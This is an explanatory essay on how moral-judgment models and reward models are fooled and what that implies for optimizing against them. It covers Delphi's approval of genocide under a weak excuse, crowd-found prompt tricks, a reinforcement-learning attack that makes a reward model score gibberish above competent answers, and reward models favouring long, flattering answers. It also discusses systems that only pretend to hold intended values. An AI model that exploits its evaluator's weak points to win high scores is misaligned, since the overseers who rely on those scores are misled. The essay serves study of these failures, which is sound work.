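# How easily learned models of moral judgment are fooled, and what that shows about optimizing them

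## What a moral judgment model is, and what counts as fooling one

A moral judgment model takes a description of an action and returns a verdict on it, such as right, wrong, acceptable or rude. The best-known one is Delphi, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI put online for public use in October 2021. Delphi returned a negative verdict on genocide, but when asked "should I commit genocide if it makes everybody happy?" it returned "you should", as IFLScience repeated from Vox. According to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021), users could get Delphi to approve any immoral act by adding nearly the same phrase to the end of a query.

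Companies often train chatbots using models similar to Delphi. Such a model learns from human preferences and scores the chatbot's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to raise those scores. A phrase that wrongly earns a high score does little harm when one person types it for fun, but it does much more if the training procedure finds it, because the chatbot will then learn to use it. AI safety researchers disagree about whether learned models of human values can withstand this kind of optimization, and part of the disagreement is over what counts as an error.

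### Three kinds of value model

A "value model" is any model that has learned to judge goodness. The simplest design is a classifier trained on labelled situations. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a dataset, ETHICS, with more than 130,000 examples. For the section on commonsense morality, paid workers wrote pairs of short first-person scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does nothing clearly wrong. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those with conflicting labels. The classifier has to predict whether the narrator of a new scenario clearly should not have acted that way. Delphi, which learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, also belongs to this group, although it can answer in words.

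A reward model gives an AI's answer a numerical score. Its training data are comparisons: one prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer the annotator preferred. To get from comparisons to scores, engineers use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the standard form:

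P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the model predicts a 0.73 probability that an annotator will prefer A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 in A's favor gives 0.95. To build the model, engineers add a small layer that outputs a single number to a language model, then adjust the whole model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator preferred A and 1.31 if the annotator preferred B.

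The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 0.73, so a score of +17 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. A more important limitation is that the score represents whatever guided the annotators' judgments of the answers they saw, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The annotators gave no information about text unlike those answers, but the reward model will still score it.

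A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge without being trained for it. The researcher puts the case into the prompt and asks for a verdict. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum whose users describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Four language models from 2024 and 2025 had to choose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or no verdict is possible. The instructions are in effect part of the judge, and changing them can change the verdict, just as changing the case can. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, take the verdict from what a model does. In one of their simulations, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak and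 either enters the code for an intervention or waits for human approval.

### Verdict flips, the noise floor and adversarial inputs

A verdict flip is a change in a model's verdict after an edit that should not affect it. To establish one, a researcher first has to show that the edit caused the change. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. The noise floor is the rate at which a model's verdict changes when the same input is repeated.

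van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured it by running every unedited dilemma three times and counting the cases in which the three verdicts were not identical. The result was 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. After trivial edits to the text, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 7.3% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 8.2%. The two rates look alike, but the first is almost double that model's noise floor and the second lies well below it. The comparison is rough, though. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one rerun has to depart from the usual verdict, so a floor counted this way is somewhat too high and makes the edits look more innocent than they are. Classifiers and reward models largely escape the difficulty, since they compute the same number from the same text every time.

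An adversarial input is one that a person or program chose because the model misjudges it. That deliberate choice distinguishes it from an ordinary error. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's verdicts matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of held-out examples. Yet users needed only a few words to get Delphi to approve of genocide. Both can be true because the percentage is an average over cases from the same collection as the training data, while the users went looking for exceptions.

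### Five kinds of edit

The mildest edit is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites removed the forum's jargon, changing "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" At least three of the four models changed their verdict.

Another change is to add a detail with no moral relevance. When the researchers inserted "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season" into the story of a quarrel in a relationship, at least three of the four models again changed their verdicts. The researchers chose these examples because so many of the models changed their verdicts. Most such insertions had no effect.

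The phrase about everybody being happy is a different kind of addition, an excuse that is relevant but far too weak. Jiang and colleagues cite "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as a query on which Delphi made a mistake that humans rarely make. The AI Weirdness blog post *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?* found that adding "if I really want to" was enough to get murder excused. The cases in the ETHICS dataset are much more ordinary. Asked to walk someone's dog, a person may reply that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago, or that the neighbors don't walk theirs. Both replies have the form of an excuse, and a model has to learn which one is good enough.

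A loaded redescription swaps neutral words for charged ones. The Verge reported that Delphi returned "okay" for "having an abortion" and "murder" for "aborting a baby".

Finally, an attack can replace the content altogether with nonsense text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce strings that a leading reward model would score highly, whether or not the strings meant anything. The better of their two attacks averaged +43.78 on a set of test prompts, while answers written by GPT-5 averaged +17.48. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a predicted probability of about four in a trillion that an annotator would choose the GPT-5 answer over the gibberish.

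Only the paraphrase and the idle detail are strictly irrelevant. They change nothing that could bear on the verdict, so both versions of the case deserve the same one. If a model returns different verdicts, a researcher knows that at least one is wrong without having to know which. This is very useful in ethics, where, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva put it, "correctness" is undefined. But it is hard to write edits that really are irrelevant. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edited dilemmas, including ones with added excuses and accusations, and judged that every one preserved the core conflict. The researchers still concede that retelling a story from another point of view can subtly change who seems to be acting and with what intent.

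Unlike a paraphrase, an excuse adds something a judge ought to weigh. Delphi said "it's wrong" to kill a bear, "it's okay" to kill a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" to kill a bear to please a child, and nobody would want a model that ignored the difference. Everybody's happiness is relevant too, and it is all that matters to a utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. People don't take the question about genocide literally, but if one did, one could defend Delphi's answer, because a genocide that made literally everybody happy, victims included, would be a very strange event and not obviously the crime we have in mind. If people weigh an excuse and keep their verdict, a model that drops the verdict has given the excuse a weight that people don't, and has made an error. To prove this error, unlike an error on a paraphrase, we need to know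 what people say about the edited case, which requires a survey for excuses subtler than the one for genocide.

Libert and colleagues offer a partial solution. They increase a single morally relevant quantity in steps, such as the harm from the chemical leak, which ranges from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. The agent may hold to one course throughout or switch once at some threshold, but it may not go back and forth as the harm grows. They call this condition monotonicity, and testing for it catches some misjudgments of relevant facts without an answer key.

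Loaded redescriptions are the hardest of the five to classify. "Aborting a baby" and "having an abortion" can refer to the same act, but the first phrase presupposes that a fetus is a baby, which is a large part of what people argue about. If a model judges the two phrases differently, whether that is an error depends on what the model is for. There is no such doubt about nonsense text, because it contains nothing to weigh and no reader would prefer it to a competent answer.

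### Two meanings of "error"

A model that predicts people's verdicts makes an error when its output differs from what those people would say, whereas a model meant to be morally right makes an error when it calls a wrong act right or a right act wrong, however many people agree with it. Jiang and colleagues intended Delphi to be predictive. They trained it on the judgments of US participants, who were mainly educated and white, and they disclaim any attempt to prescribe a "moral truth". AI Weirdness described Delphi more bluntly as guesswork about what an average internet user would have answered.

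The two meanings give different results when the crowd is mistaken or divided. Suppose that most of Delphi's crowdworkers would have answered "murder" to "aborting a baby" and "okay" to "having an abortion". Then both of Delphi's outputs were correct predictions of an inconsistent crowd. Someone who wants moral truth from the model will still object that the same act cannot be both. If the crowd shares a prejudice, a perfect predictor will reproduce it. A prediction's accuracy also depends on whose opinion is being predicted. Delphi said of eating with the left hand in India that "it is normal", which may be a fair prediction of American opinion but is a poor one of Indian opinion.

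Reward models can also be judged by two standards. They are trained to predict what annotators prefer, while the developer wants better answers. Zhang and colleagues review earlier findings that reward models favor long and flattering answers, and note that such an answer can seem more thorough even to a careful human reader. When it does, the reward model predicts its annotators well but still steers the chatbot away from better answers.

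Approving of genocide for the sake of jobs, or giving gibberish a top score, is an error on either meaning. Such cases are therefore the strongest evidence about what a model has learned, since accepting them doesn't require settling any question in moral philosophy. Verdicts that flip when a case is paraphrased are nearly as strong. They are somewhat weaker evidence if people's own verdicts also shift with the wording, because a model that predicted those verdicts accurately would have to shift too.

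### Optimization pressure

An optimizer is any process that searches for inputs, answers or plans with a high score. A simple one draws many answers from a chatbot and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning is a stronger optimizer, which repeatedly adjusts a system so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. Optimization pressure is how strongly an optimizer selects for high scores. One can measure it by the number of candidates compared, or by the KL divergence between the optimized system and the original. KL divergence is the average, over the optimized system's outputs, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, measured in nats. For example, if a system now produces only outputs that originally had a combined probability of one in a thousand, and their relative probabilities haven't changed, the KL divergence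 is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. In ordinary chatbot training, engineers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the score to keep the system close to the original.

Pressure matters because some errors are too rare to find by chance. Zhang and colleagues also used the reward model to score strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). These averaged −3.42, and none scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. The reward model gave ordinary nonsense low scores, so the researchers had to search for nonsense that it overrated.

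The evidence on value models comes from four settings that put very different amounts of pressure on the model. Researchers who test fixed rewrites apply almost none, because they write the edits before they see the model's output. Their flip rates are therefore fair estimates for edits of that kind but weak evidence about the worst case. Curious users apply a little more pressure. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports over four million queries to the public demo of Delphi, and the handful that became famous did so because they were shocking.

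Automated search applies much more pressure, since a program uses each score to decide what to try next. Zhang and colleagues' attack made eight attempts at each of 10,000 prompts and needed only the reward model's scores. The heaviest pressure usually comes when engineers train a working system against a value model, because the system then goes on producing whatever the search has found. Search and training can overlap. The gibberish attack used the kind of reinforcement learning that trains chatbots, but with the KL penalty switched off, so it probably applied more pressure than a careful developer would.

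## The claim that learned value concepts are sound enough to optimize

Alignment by default is the hypothesis that AI systems trained on human data will acquire human values, or a usable concept of them, without special effort. If it is true, an optimizer could pursue what such a system has learned with good results. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, explained in detail how this could happen, but put the chance at only about 10%. Delphi's approval of genocide and the high scores for gibberish count against some steps of his argument much more than others.

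### From prediction to a concept of values

Wentworth starts with a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything those people do, so their values must be somewhere in it, just as they are in the people. But a programmer couldn't use the model to make a machine pursue those values without knowing which patterns of molecules amount to a value. Wentworth calls this missing translation the "embedding" of values in the model. He concludes that any sufficiently good predictor of people contains their values, and that the hard part is identifying them within it.

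Trees pose the same problem. A molecular model of a forest contains every tree, but no simple part of it corresponds to "tree". Neural networks, however, often end up with a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees, even when engineers train them only to predict. This happens across a variety of designs and datasets. Wentworth thinks the reason is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of all the information about a thing that matters far away, which comes out much the same whichever faraway things one considers. For an observer across a field, a tree's height matters but the exact position of a molecule in its bark does not, because noise in the air between them wipes out that information. Networks are too small to track every molecule, so they need summaries like this, and different networks should arrive at similar ones.

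The natural abstraction hypothesis generalizes the point. The forum post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* defines it as the claim that a wide class of models will eventually build abstractions similar to human ones just by observing the world.

Wentworth argues that human values are among these abstractions. In his view, "human" is as natural a concept as "tree", and values are part of the information in the concept "human" in roughly the way that branching patterns are part of the information in "tree". Evolution put both human values and trees together haphazardly, so a haphazard origin doesn't prevent something from being a natural concept. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

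The case looks especially good for language models. A model that predicts internet text has to predict people, whose conversations are full of kindness, honor and betrayal. *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* identifies no simpler set of concepts that would predict so much of what people write. The concepts don't have to be well defined. Fairness isn't, and *Best arguments* expects a model to learn it about as fuzzily as people do.

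### From the concept to behavior

Even if a network has learned a value concept, the developer still has to get a system to act on it, which requires data on what people want, such as the comparisons used to train reward models. These data are only a proxy for people's values, so a system that fits them perfectly will also fit the annotators' biases, including any preference for long and flattering answers.

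Wentworth suggests that poor data might help. If the data are noisy enough, human values explain them about as well as a precise account of how the annotators behaved. The pretrained network already contains a simple embedding of values, so the easiest way for the new system to score well may be to use that embedding. The system would then be using, in his words, "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy."

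In an invented example, true quality predicts 85% of the annotators' choices, and "what looks good to a hurried annotator" predicts 88%. Over 100 comparisons the difference is about three choices, which could easily be luck. Over 100,000 comparisons it is about 3,000, and training will favor the annotators' habits even if the model learned the concept of quality first and could use it more easily. So the data have to be good enough to pick out human values but not good enough to reveal the process that produced them. Wentworth admits that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

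He expects most of the objectives people actually use to fail, because even a little data will distinguish them from human values. If developers tried many objectives and kept the systems that seemed to behave well, they would be selecting for systems that look well behaved. He names deception, which needn't be intentional, as the main way this could go wrong. He gave this stage a 10–20% chance of success if the network has the concept. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it does gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%, which he roughly halved for the long run.

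Wentworth still thought that alignment by default might be more likely to work than some more elaborate proposals. If it works, the AI has a basically correct model of human values and can design its successors without compounding an error, whereas he thought the other proposals would yield only approximations. A review posted beneath *Alignment By Default* replied that he had looked harder for flaws in the other approaches than in this one. Wentworth also conceded that nobody could tell for sure whether it had worked.

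### Whether values themselves are natural abstractions

Wentworth later clarified that he was fairly confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, because people care about trees, cars and other people, and not about quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He was much less confident that values themselves are, since they vary across cultures far more than opinions about what is a tree. He said nearly everyone he had talked to about the post had missed this distinction. The original post had attached the 70% to human values, so quoting it that way overstates his later view.

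A model can have good concepts of genocide, happiness and people and still combine them into a terrible verdict, so Delphi's mistakes are almost no evidence against Wentworth's clarified claim. But that claim is also much less useful for optimization, which requires a way to weigh the things people care about against one another, not just a list of them.

Another review beneath the post said that "human values" can mean two very different things. The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, which the reviewer doubted he would recognize even if he saw ten examples. The second is whatever people mean when they use the phrase. A language model would surely learn that concept, but it is a contradictory mess. The reviewer expected that an AI maximizing "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the words would produce displays of virtue and do little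 to improve the world. This is close to the distinction between a model that predicts people's moral verdicts and one meant to be morally right. A system trained on human text can learn what people would say is right much more easily than what is right.

There may also be too many value concepts. Steiner, in *Take 4*, observes that people have many vocabularies for talking about one another, which contain several different concepts called "human values". If any of these is natural, probably nearly all of them are, and they may even form a continuum. The values that people profess, the values that their choices reveal, and the values that they would endorse on reflection all favor treating a sick child, but they may differ on whether a man who scrolls through his phone until 3 a.m. is getting what he values. A system can't learn which concept the developer had in mind from a few labelled examples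 about sick children. Steiner thinks the plan can survive this, but that developers have to choose their examples more carefully because the structure of the world does less to single out the intended concept.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* tentatively replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. It argues that a concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favor it, and that AI systems will mostly use the most natural concept available. For values, the post's guess is that this concept is a minimal model of what the different value concepts have in common. A reply beneath the post claims that optimizing such a model would be existentially safe. A commenter objected that this concedes Steiner's point, since the system would then learn something other than the values we want it to optimize.

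The commenter seems to be right. Value concepts agree mainly about familiar cases, so their common core may give little guidance about unfamiliar ones, and strong optimization tends to produce unfamiliar ones. Nobody in the discussion gives an argument that the core is safe in those cases. A comment under *Take 4* suggests asking less of an AI, which might carry out one technical task, avoid strange side effects and strong optimization of the world, and then shut down. It would need a good concept of a side effect, but not the correct concept of human values.

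### Faces

In an older argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, claimed that value is fragile, so even a small mistake about values would be disastrous. He argued that if a description of what people want leaves out one component, optimizing that description may produce a future worth almost nothing. If it left out boredom, for example, the best future by that description might be a single perfect moment repeated again and again.

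In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) objected that learning systems don't make mistakes of this kind. Human faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose doesn't look human, yet networks that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. Grace showed eight computer-generated faces, which she said she had not cherry-picked, and reported that almost none of the faces on a website that generates them were blatantly misshapen, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but a system trained on a lot of data is more likely to get many things slightly wrong. Grace thinks slight errors about values may be tolerable, since people's values also differ from each other's. She expects the gap between learned and human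 values to shrink with more data, unless training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values.

Critics replied that generating faces is the wrong test. A face generator produces typical faces like those in the photographs it learned from. An AI that pursues values has to compare plans and choose the best, so it is more like a network that scores images for how face-like they are, and the right test is to look at the highest-scoring image, which generally isn't a face. A program that freely adjusts pixels to raise an image classifier's score tends to produce noise and odd repeating patterns, partly because classifiers rely on non-robust features, which predict the label but mean nothing to people.

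Grace's defenders answered that nobody makes faces by maximizing such a score, and that even the most typical face a generator can produce looks normal. This is a fair defense of her argument that learned models don't leave out anything important. It is less reassuring about a system that has to do better than typical. If you want an exceptionally good essay, you need to be able to tell which essay is best as well as produce ordinary ones.

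Faces are also unusual in that people recognize them almost perfectly. We are much worse at recognizing good plans. A plan can look wonderful to everyone who labels it and still be awful, and more data will only teach the system to agree with the labelers. Wentworth's noisy data were supposed to get around this same difficulty.

### Three claims to keep apart

People on both sides of this debate say that AI systems do or don't "learn human values", and they can mean any of the following:

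- **Claim A:** the system represents human values somewhere inside it.
- **Claim B:** a readout of that representation is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- **Claim C:** the readout stays accurate on inputs that a person or program selected for their high scores.

A readout is whatever turns the system's internal state into a verdict or a score, such as a prompt for a verdict or the layer that outputs a reward model's score. Wentworth's molecular simulation satisfies claim A but has no readout. Grace's example of faces supports something like claim B, in a domain where checking is easy. Claim C must hold for an optimizer that searches widely for the highest-scoring plan.

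A readout can satisfy B and badly fail C. Suppose a readout is 99.99% accurate, but the one plan in 10,000 that it misjudges is terrible and gets a top score. An optimizer that draws ten plans at random and picks the one with the highest score will encounter a terrible plan about once in a thousand attempts. If it draws 100,000 plans, it will almost certainly find a terrible one and choose it.

It is hard to find evidence against claim A in its weakest form, because any good predictor of human behavior must contain human values in some form. The more useful version, that the embedding is simple, can be tested. One of the reviews beneath *Alignment By Default* restates Wentworth's thesis as the claim that a system that has already learned to predict the world should need fewer labels to learn human values. There would be evidence against a simple embedding if pretrained networks needed as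 many moral labels as untrained ones to reach the same accuracy, or if every kind of readout failed even with plenty of labels.

Evidence against claim B is easier to get. A researcher can compare a model's verdicts with people's on cases not chosen for their difficulty, or make trivial edits to the cases and check whether the verdicts flip more often than the noise floor would explain. Delphi's high agreement with crowdworkers supports the claim if those crowdworkers are the standard. GPT-4.1's verdicts flipped after trivial edits at almost double its noise floor, which counts somewhat against the claim.

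Strictly speaking, Claim C fails if a search finds even one input that scores high but deserves a low score, as the search for gibberish did. In practice, the amount of searching matters too, because a readout that fails only after a billion attempts may be good enough for an optimizer that makes a hundred.

A flipped verdict is more direct evidence about B and C than about A, because the network first turns a description into an internal representation, and the readout then turns that representation into a verdict. A wrong verdict could come from either stage. Delphi may never have represented what is wrong with genocide, or it may have done so, but its training on short everyday judgments led the readout to treat acts as usually acceptable when happiness is mentioned. To find out which, a researcher would have to get at the same knowledge another way, for example by training a separate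 classifier on the network's internal activity. If the same flip appeared with every readout, the error would probably lie in the representation.

A flip counts mainly against B if it came from an edit that a researcher chose in advance, and mainly against C if users went looking for it.

An optimist can therefore accept all the flips and still believe claim A. But claim A is then of little use to an optimizer, as Wentworth recognized when he named identifying the embedding as the main limiting factor. A value concept that nobody can read out reliably is not a safe target for a search. The optimist can instead deny that an AI with good values would search for plans that its own judgment overrates. A grader-optimizer would search for such plans because it aims only at a high output from its evaluator.

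## Delphi and the public that tried to trick it

Delphi is convenient for comparing accuracy on ordinary inputs (claim B) with accuracy on inputs chosen to break the model (claim C), because its developers measured its accuracy with standard tests and then put it online, where anyone could try to break it.

### How Delphi learned

Delphi started as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers had already trained a copy of it on several collections of common-sense questions and called the result UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues built on UNICORN because moral verdicts often depend on how the world works. For example, judging whether one may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what happens when metal touches a live wire.

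They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgments. About 1.5 million of these come from Social Chemistry, a dataset of rules of thumb about everyday behavior. Another 144,000 come from short stories in which a character acts well or badly, 28,000 from a dataset about prejudice in social media posts, and 21,000 from ETHICS. Many of the situations began as Reddit posts, but as The Verge explained, paid crowdworkers supplied the verdicts, following instructions to answer by what they took to be US moral norms.

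The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many decisions people made, because software generated more examples from existing ones. From the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", for instance, it produced "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and marked that as a statement to reject. The researchers also turned statements into questions and added circumstances or intentions to descriptions of bare actions. They varied grammar, punctuation and capital letters so that Delphi would learn to ignore such differences. Delphi therefore had some training against the mildest kind of edit before the public saw it.

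Delphi classifies each situation as good, bad, or up to the individual, and returns a short phrase such as "it's rude". If the input is a statement, it returns agreement or disagreement.

### What the tests measured

The introduction to Jiang and colleagues' article describes Delphi's 92.8% accuracy on unseen items as agreement with crowdworkers' labels. But according to the methods section, the researchers sampled 1,000 items and asked three new crowdworkers per item whether Delphi's answer was plausible. This is an easier test, because someone who wouldn't have called an act rude may still find "it's rude" a plausible answer.

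GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from 2020, scored 60.2%, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5%. Neither was given any examples of the task. When the researchers put some examples into GPT-3's prompt, its score rose to 82.8%, so much of its deficit probably came from unfamiliarity with the format and with this crowd's habits, both of which Delphi had been trained on extensively.

A less famous result bears more directly on whether pretrained networks already contain a usable concept of values. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, and 93.2% with the full set. A network that needs so few labels probably learned most of the relevant information in pretraining, as the hypothesis of alignment by default predicts. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had compared Delphi with a network trained on the same few examples but not pretrained.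 The result is also discouraging in one way, because a thousand times more data removed only about half of the remaining errors.

To test Delphi on more complicated cases, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple actions. Mowing the lawn late at night is "rude", for example, but "okay" if you live in the middle of nowhere. The added context always moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the researchers also took the size of the shift into account.

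Jiang and colleagues call Delphi "robust against minimal alterations in context", meaning that its verdict changes correctly when the wording changes in a small but important way. In most discussions of adversarial inputs, robustness means nearly the opposite, that a verdict stays the same when someone tries to change it with words that shouldn't matter. A model can be very robust in the first sense and still be far too easily swayed by irrelevant wording.

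The score for direction can't detect that fault. Suppose people rate genocide as utterly wrong and genocide that makes everybody happy as slightly less wrong. A model that moves from "it's wrong" to "it's okay" moves in the same direction as they do, so it gets full marks. The lower score does take the size of the change into account, and by that measure Delphi disagreed with people in about a quarter of cases, which in hindsight was a warning about how it handled excuses.

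The 259 situations did include some bad excuses, and Delphi rejected several of them. It still called speaking loudly in a library "rude" if you were "mad at the librarian for no good reason". But the phrase "for no good reason" makes it obvious that the excuse is bad. The public soon tried bad excuses without such wording.

### What users found

Delphi went online on October 14, 2021, as Ask Delphi, and every answer came with a link for sharing it on Twitter. The site received three million different queries in a few weeks, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. Many users were trying to get Delphi to make mistakes.

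Delphi's best-known failures, including its approval of genocide, came from questions that added a weak excuse. The Verge reported that Delphi labeled eating babies "okay" as long as you were "really, really hungry". Delphi labeled drunk driving wrong, but it was fine with "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". The last example adds an excuse and also replaces "drunk" with the milder "a few beers", so we can't tell which change altered the verdict.

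An irrelevant detail could turn Delphi's approval into disapproval. When users added "without apologizing" to "standing still" or "making pancakes", Delphi labeled the act rude. Almost everyone who makes pancakes does so without apologizing, so the phrase adds no information about the act. But in conversation, people mention a missing apology only when they think somebody owed one. Delphi's answer is consistent with a model that has learned to link the phrase with rudeness from other sentences and applies that link where it makes no sense.

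Loaded words also skewed Delphi's judgments, as with the two phrases for abortion. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, two philosophers writing for the Carnegie Council, recall that the first version of Delphi condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children. Delphi made the opposite mistake when vile content was mildly worded. The Verge found that Delphi returned "good" for a white supremacist slogan about securing "a future for white children", which sounds harmless to anyone who doesn't know where it comes from.

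The failures in these reports include no plain paraphrases or nonsense text, but that is weak evidence that Delphi handled either well. Few people would bother to share two dull wordings of the same question that got different answers, because they aren't funny.

Some of the answers that people mocked weren't flips. Allen and Karlan complain that Delphi approved of spending $15, $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and objected only at $15 billion. That threshold is absurdly high, but the pattern passes the monotonicity test that Libert and colleagues propose, because the verdict changes once as the sum grows and never changes back.

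The users had no access to Delphi's internals and no numerical score to guide them. They typed sentences, read the answers and tried again, and adding a few words was often enough to fool it. An optimizer that could try thousands of phrasings would presumably have found many more errors than these casual users did.

The shared examples can't be used to calculate an error rate, because people share the answers that shock or amuse them, and nobody knows how many failed attempts lie behind each success. Measuring a rate requires fixing the questions in advance, as Jiang and colleagues did when they tested Delphi for bias. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. It rejected about 6% of the statements about groups defined by wealth or class. When "have" was changed to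 "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. The additional rejections under the first wording may not have been mistakes, because that wording can be read as a claim about how the world is, and poor people are denied property in parts of the world.

The system was also changing while people tested it. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to tick three boxes accepting its terms. The team added filters and seems to have switched off a feature that compared two actions and had rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. By version 1.0.4 the verdict on mashing potatoes was gone. So if someone couldn't reproduce a famous answer a month after the launch, that showed very little about whether the answer had been genuine or whether a slightly different phrase would still have worked.

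### Why a high score didn't protect it

The number of queries is part of the explanation. Even if the public's questions had been like the test items, an error rate of 7.2% would have produced 216,000 errors in three million queries. If only one in a thousand of those errors had been outrageous, people would have had more than 200 to share. But the questions weren't like the test items. GeekWire reported that Delphi's accuracy fell from 92.1% in the laboratory, the figure in the first version of the paper, to "a little over 80%" in public use, though it didn't explain how this was measured. At 80% accuracy, three million queries would produce 600,000 errors.

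The data is the larger part of the explanation. The Norm Bank describes the lives of people who post on Reddit or write to advice columns, who rarely ask about genocide. Jiang and colleagues later found that trade-offs like "mass genocide for greater good" were under-represented, and collected judgments on such queries to train a successor, Delphi+. A test on a random sample of the Norm Bank can't reveal these gaps, because the sample has them too.

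A learned shortcut could plausibly explain Delphi's genocide verdict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 98 of every 100 training examples that mention making people happy describe acceptable acts, such as baking a cake or visiting a grandparent. A model that approved of everything containing such a phrase would be right on 98% of those examples and 98% of test items from the same source, so the test would reward the shortcut. The flaw would become obvious only when someone attached the phrase to an atrocity, which hardly anybody did until the public started using Delphi. It is uncertain whether Delphi worked this way. Liwei Jiang, the lead researcher, told GeekWire, "We don't actually know why it's predicting stuff".

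The gap in the data explains Delphi's failure, but people don't need examples of genocide with various justifications to know that a cheerful phrase can't outweigh mass murder. They can weigh a harm against a benefit even when they have never seen the two together. Delphi seemed to do this for lawns and phone calls, but it's hard to tell whether it was weighing harms and benefits or relying on learned associations, because both would give the same answers in those cases.

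### A questionnaire for Delphi

The public's examples are scattered, so they don't show whether Delphi had learned any general principles. To investigate this, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested version 1.0.4 with questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Because Delphi was sensitive to phrasing, they didn't rely on single answers. For one questionnaire, they wrote ten versions of each of the 44 statements and combined the results.

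Delphi's answers formed a fairly coherent profile. It gave the most weight to personal autonomy, and it ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. On a scale of utilitarian attitudes, it endorsed every item about treating all people's welfare as equally important and no item about harming someone for the greater good. It judged it wrong to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Fraser and colleagues note that this profile resembles that of young, liberal, well-educated Westerners, a group much like the people who had labelled the data.

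Individual answers were much less orderly. Delphi rejected both the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society and the statement that such an action may be wrong, although one of them has to be true. The claim that an action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition scored 3.5 out of 10 across its ten versions, while the same claim about actions in accordance with the scriptures scored 10. Despite its firm answers against harming one person for others' benefit, Delphi approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it killed one worker instead of five. It disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the streetcar. Many people give the same two answers, so they may well be accurate predictions of human opinion.

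These results suggest that Delphi had learned something of its annotators' moral views, since matching words at random would not have produced a profile resembling theirs. But the profile is an average over many wordings, and the answer to any one wording can deviate from it. A user who can choose the wording can look for one that produces such a deviation. The questionnaire results can't be compared directly with the genocide verdict, because the team had updated Delphi in between, and the newer version might have rejected the genocide question too.

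The update also changed the verdict on "aborting a baby" from "It's murder" to "It's acceptable". This made it consistent with the earlier verdict on "having an abortion". Fraser and colleagues grant that the new answer may be closer to the average American view, but object that it leaves out a large minority who think abortion is morally wrong. They cite a 2021 poll in which 39% of Americans thought abortion should be illegal in all or most cases. A single verdict can't describe a divided public, even if it is consistent with the model's other verdicts.

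### The objection to the whole project

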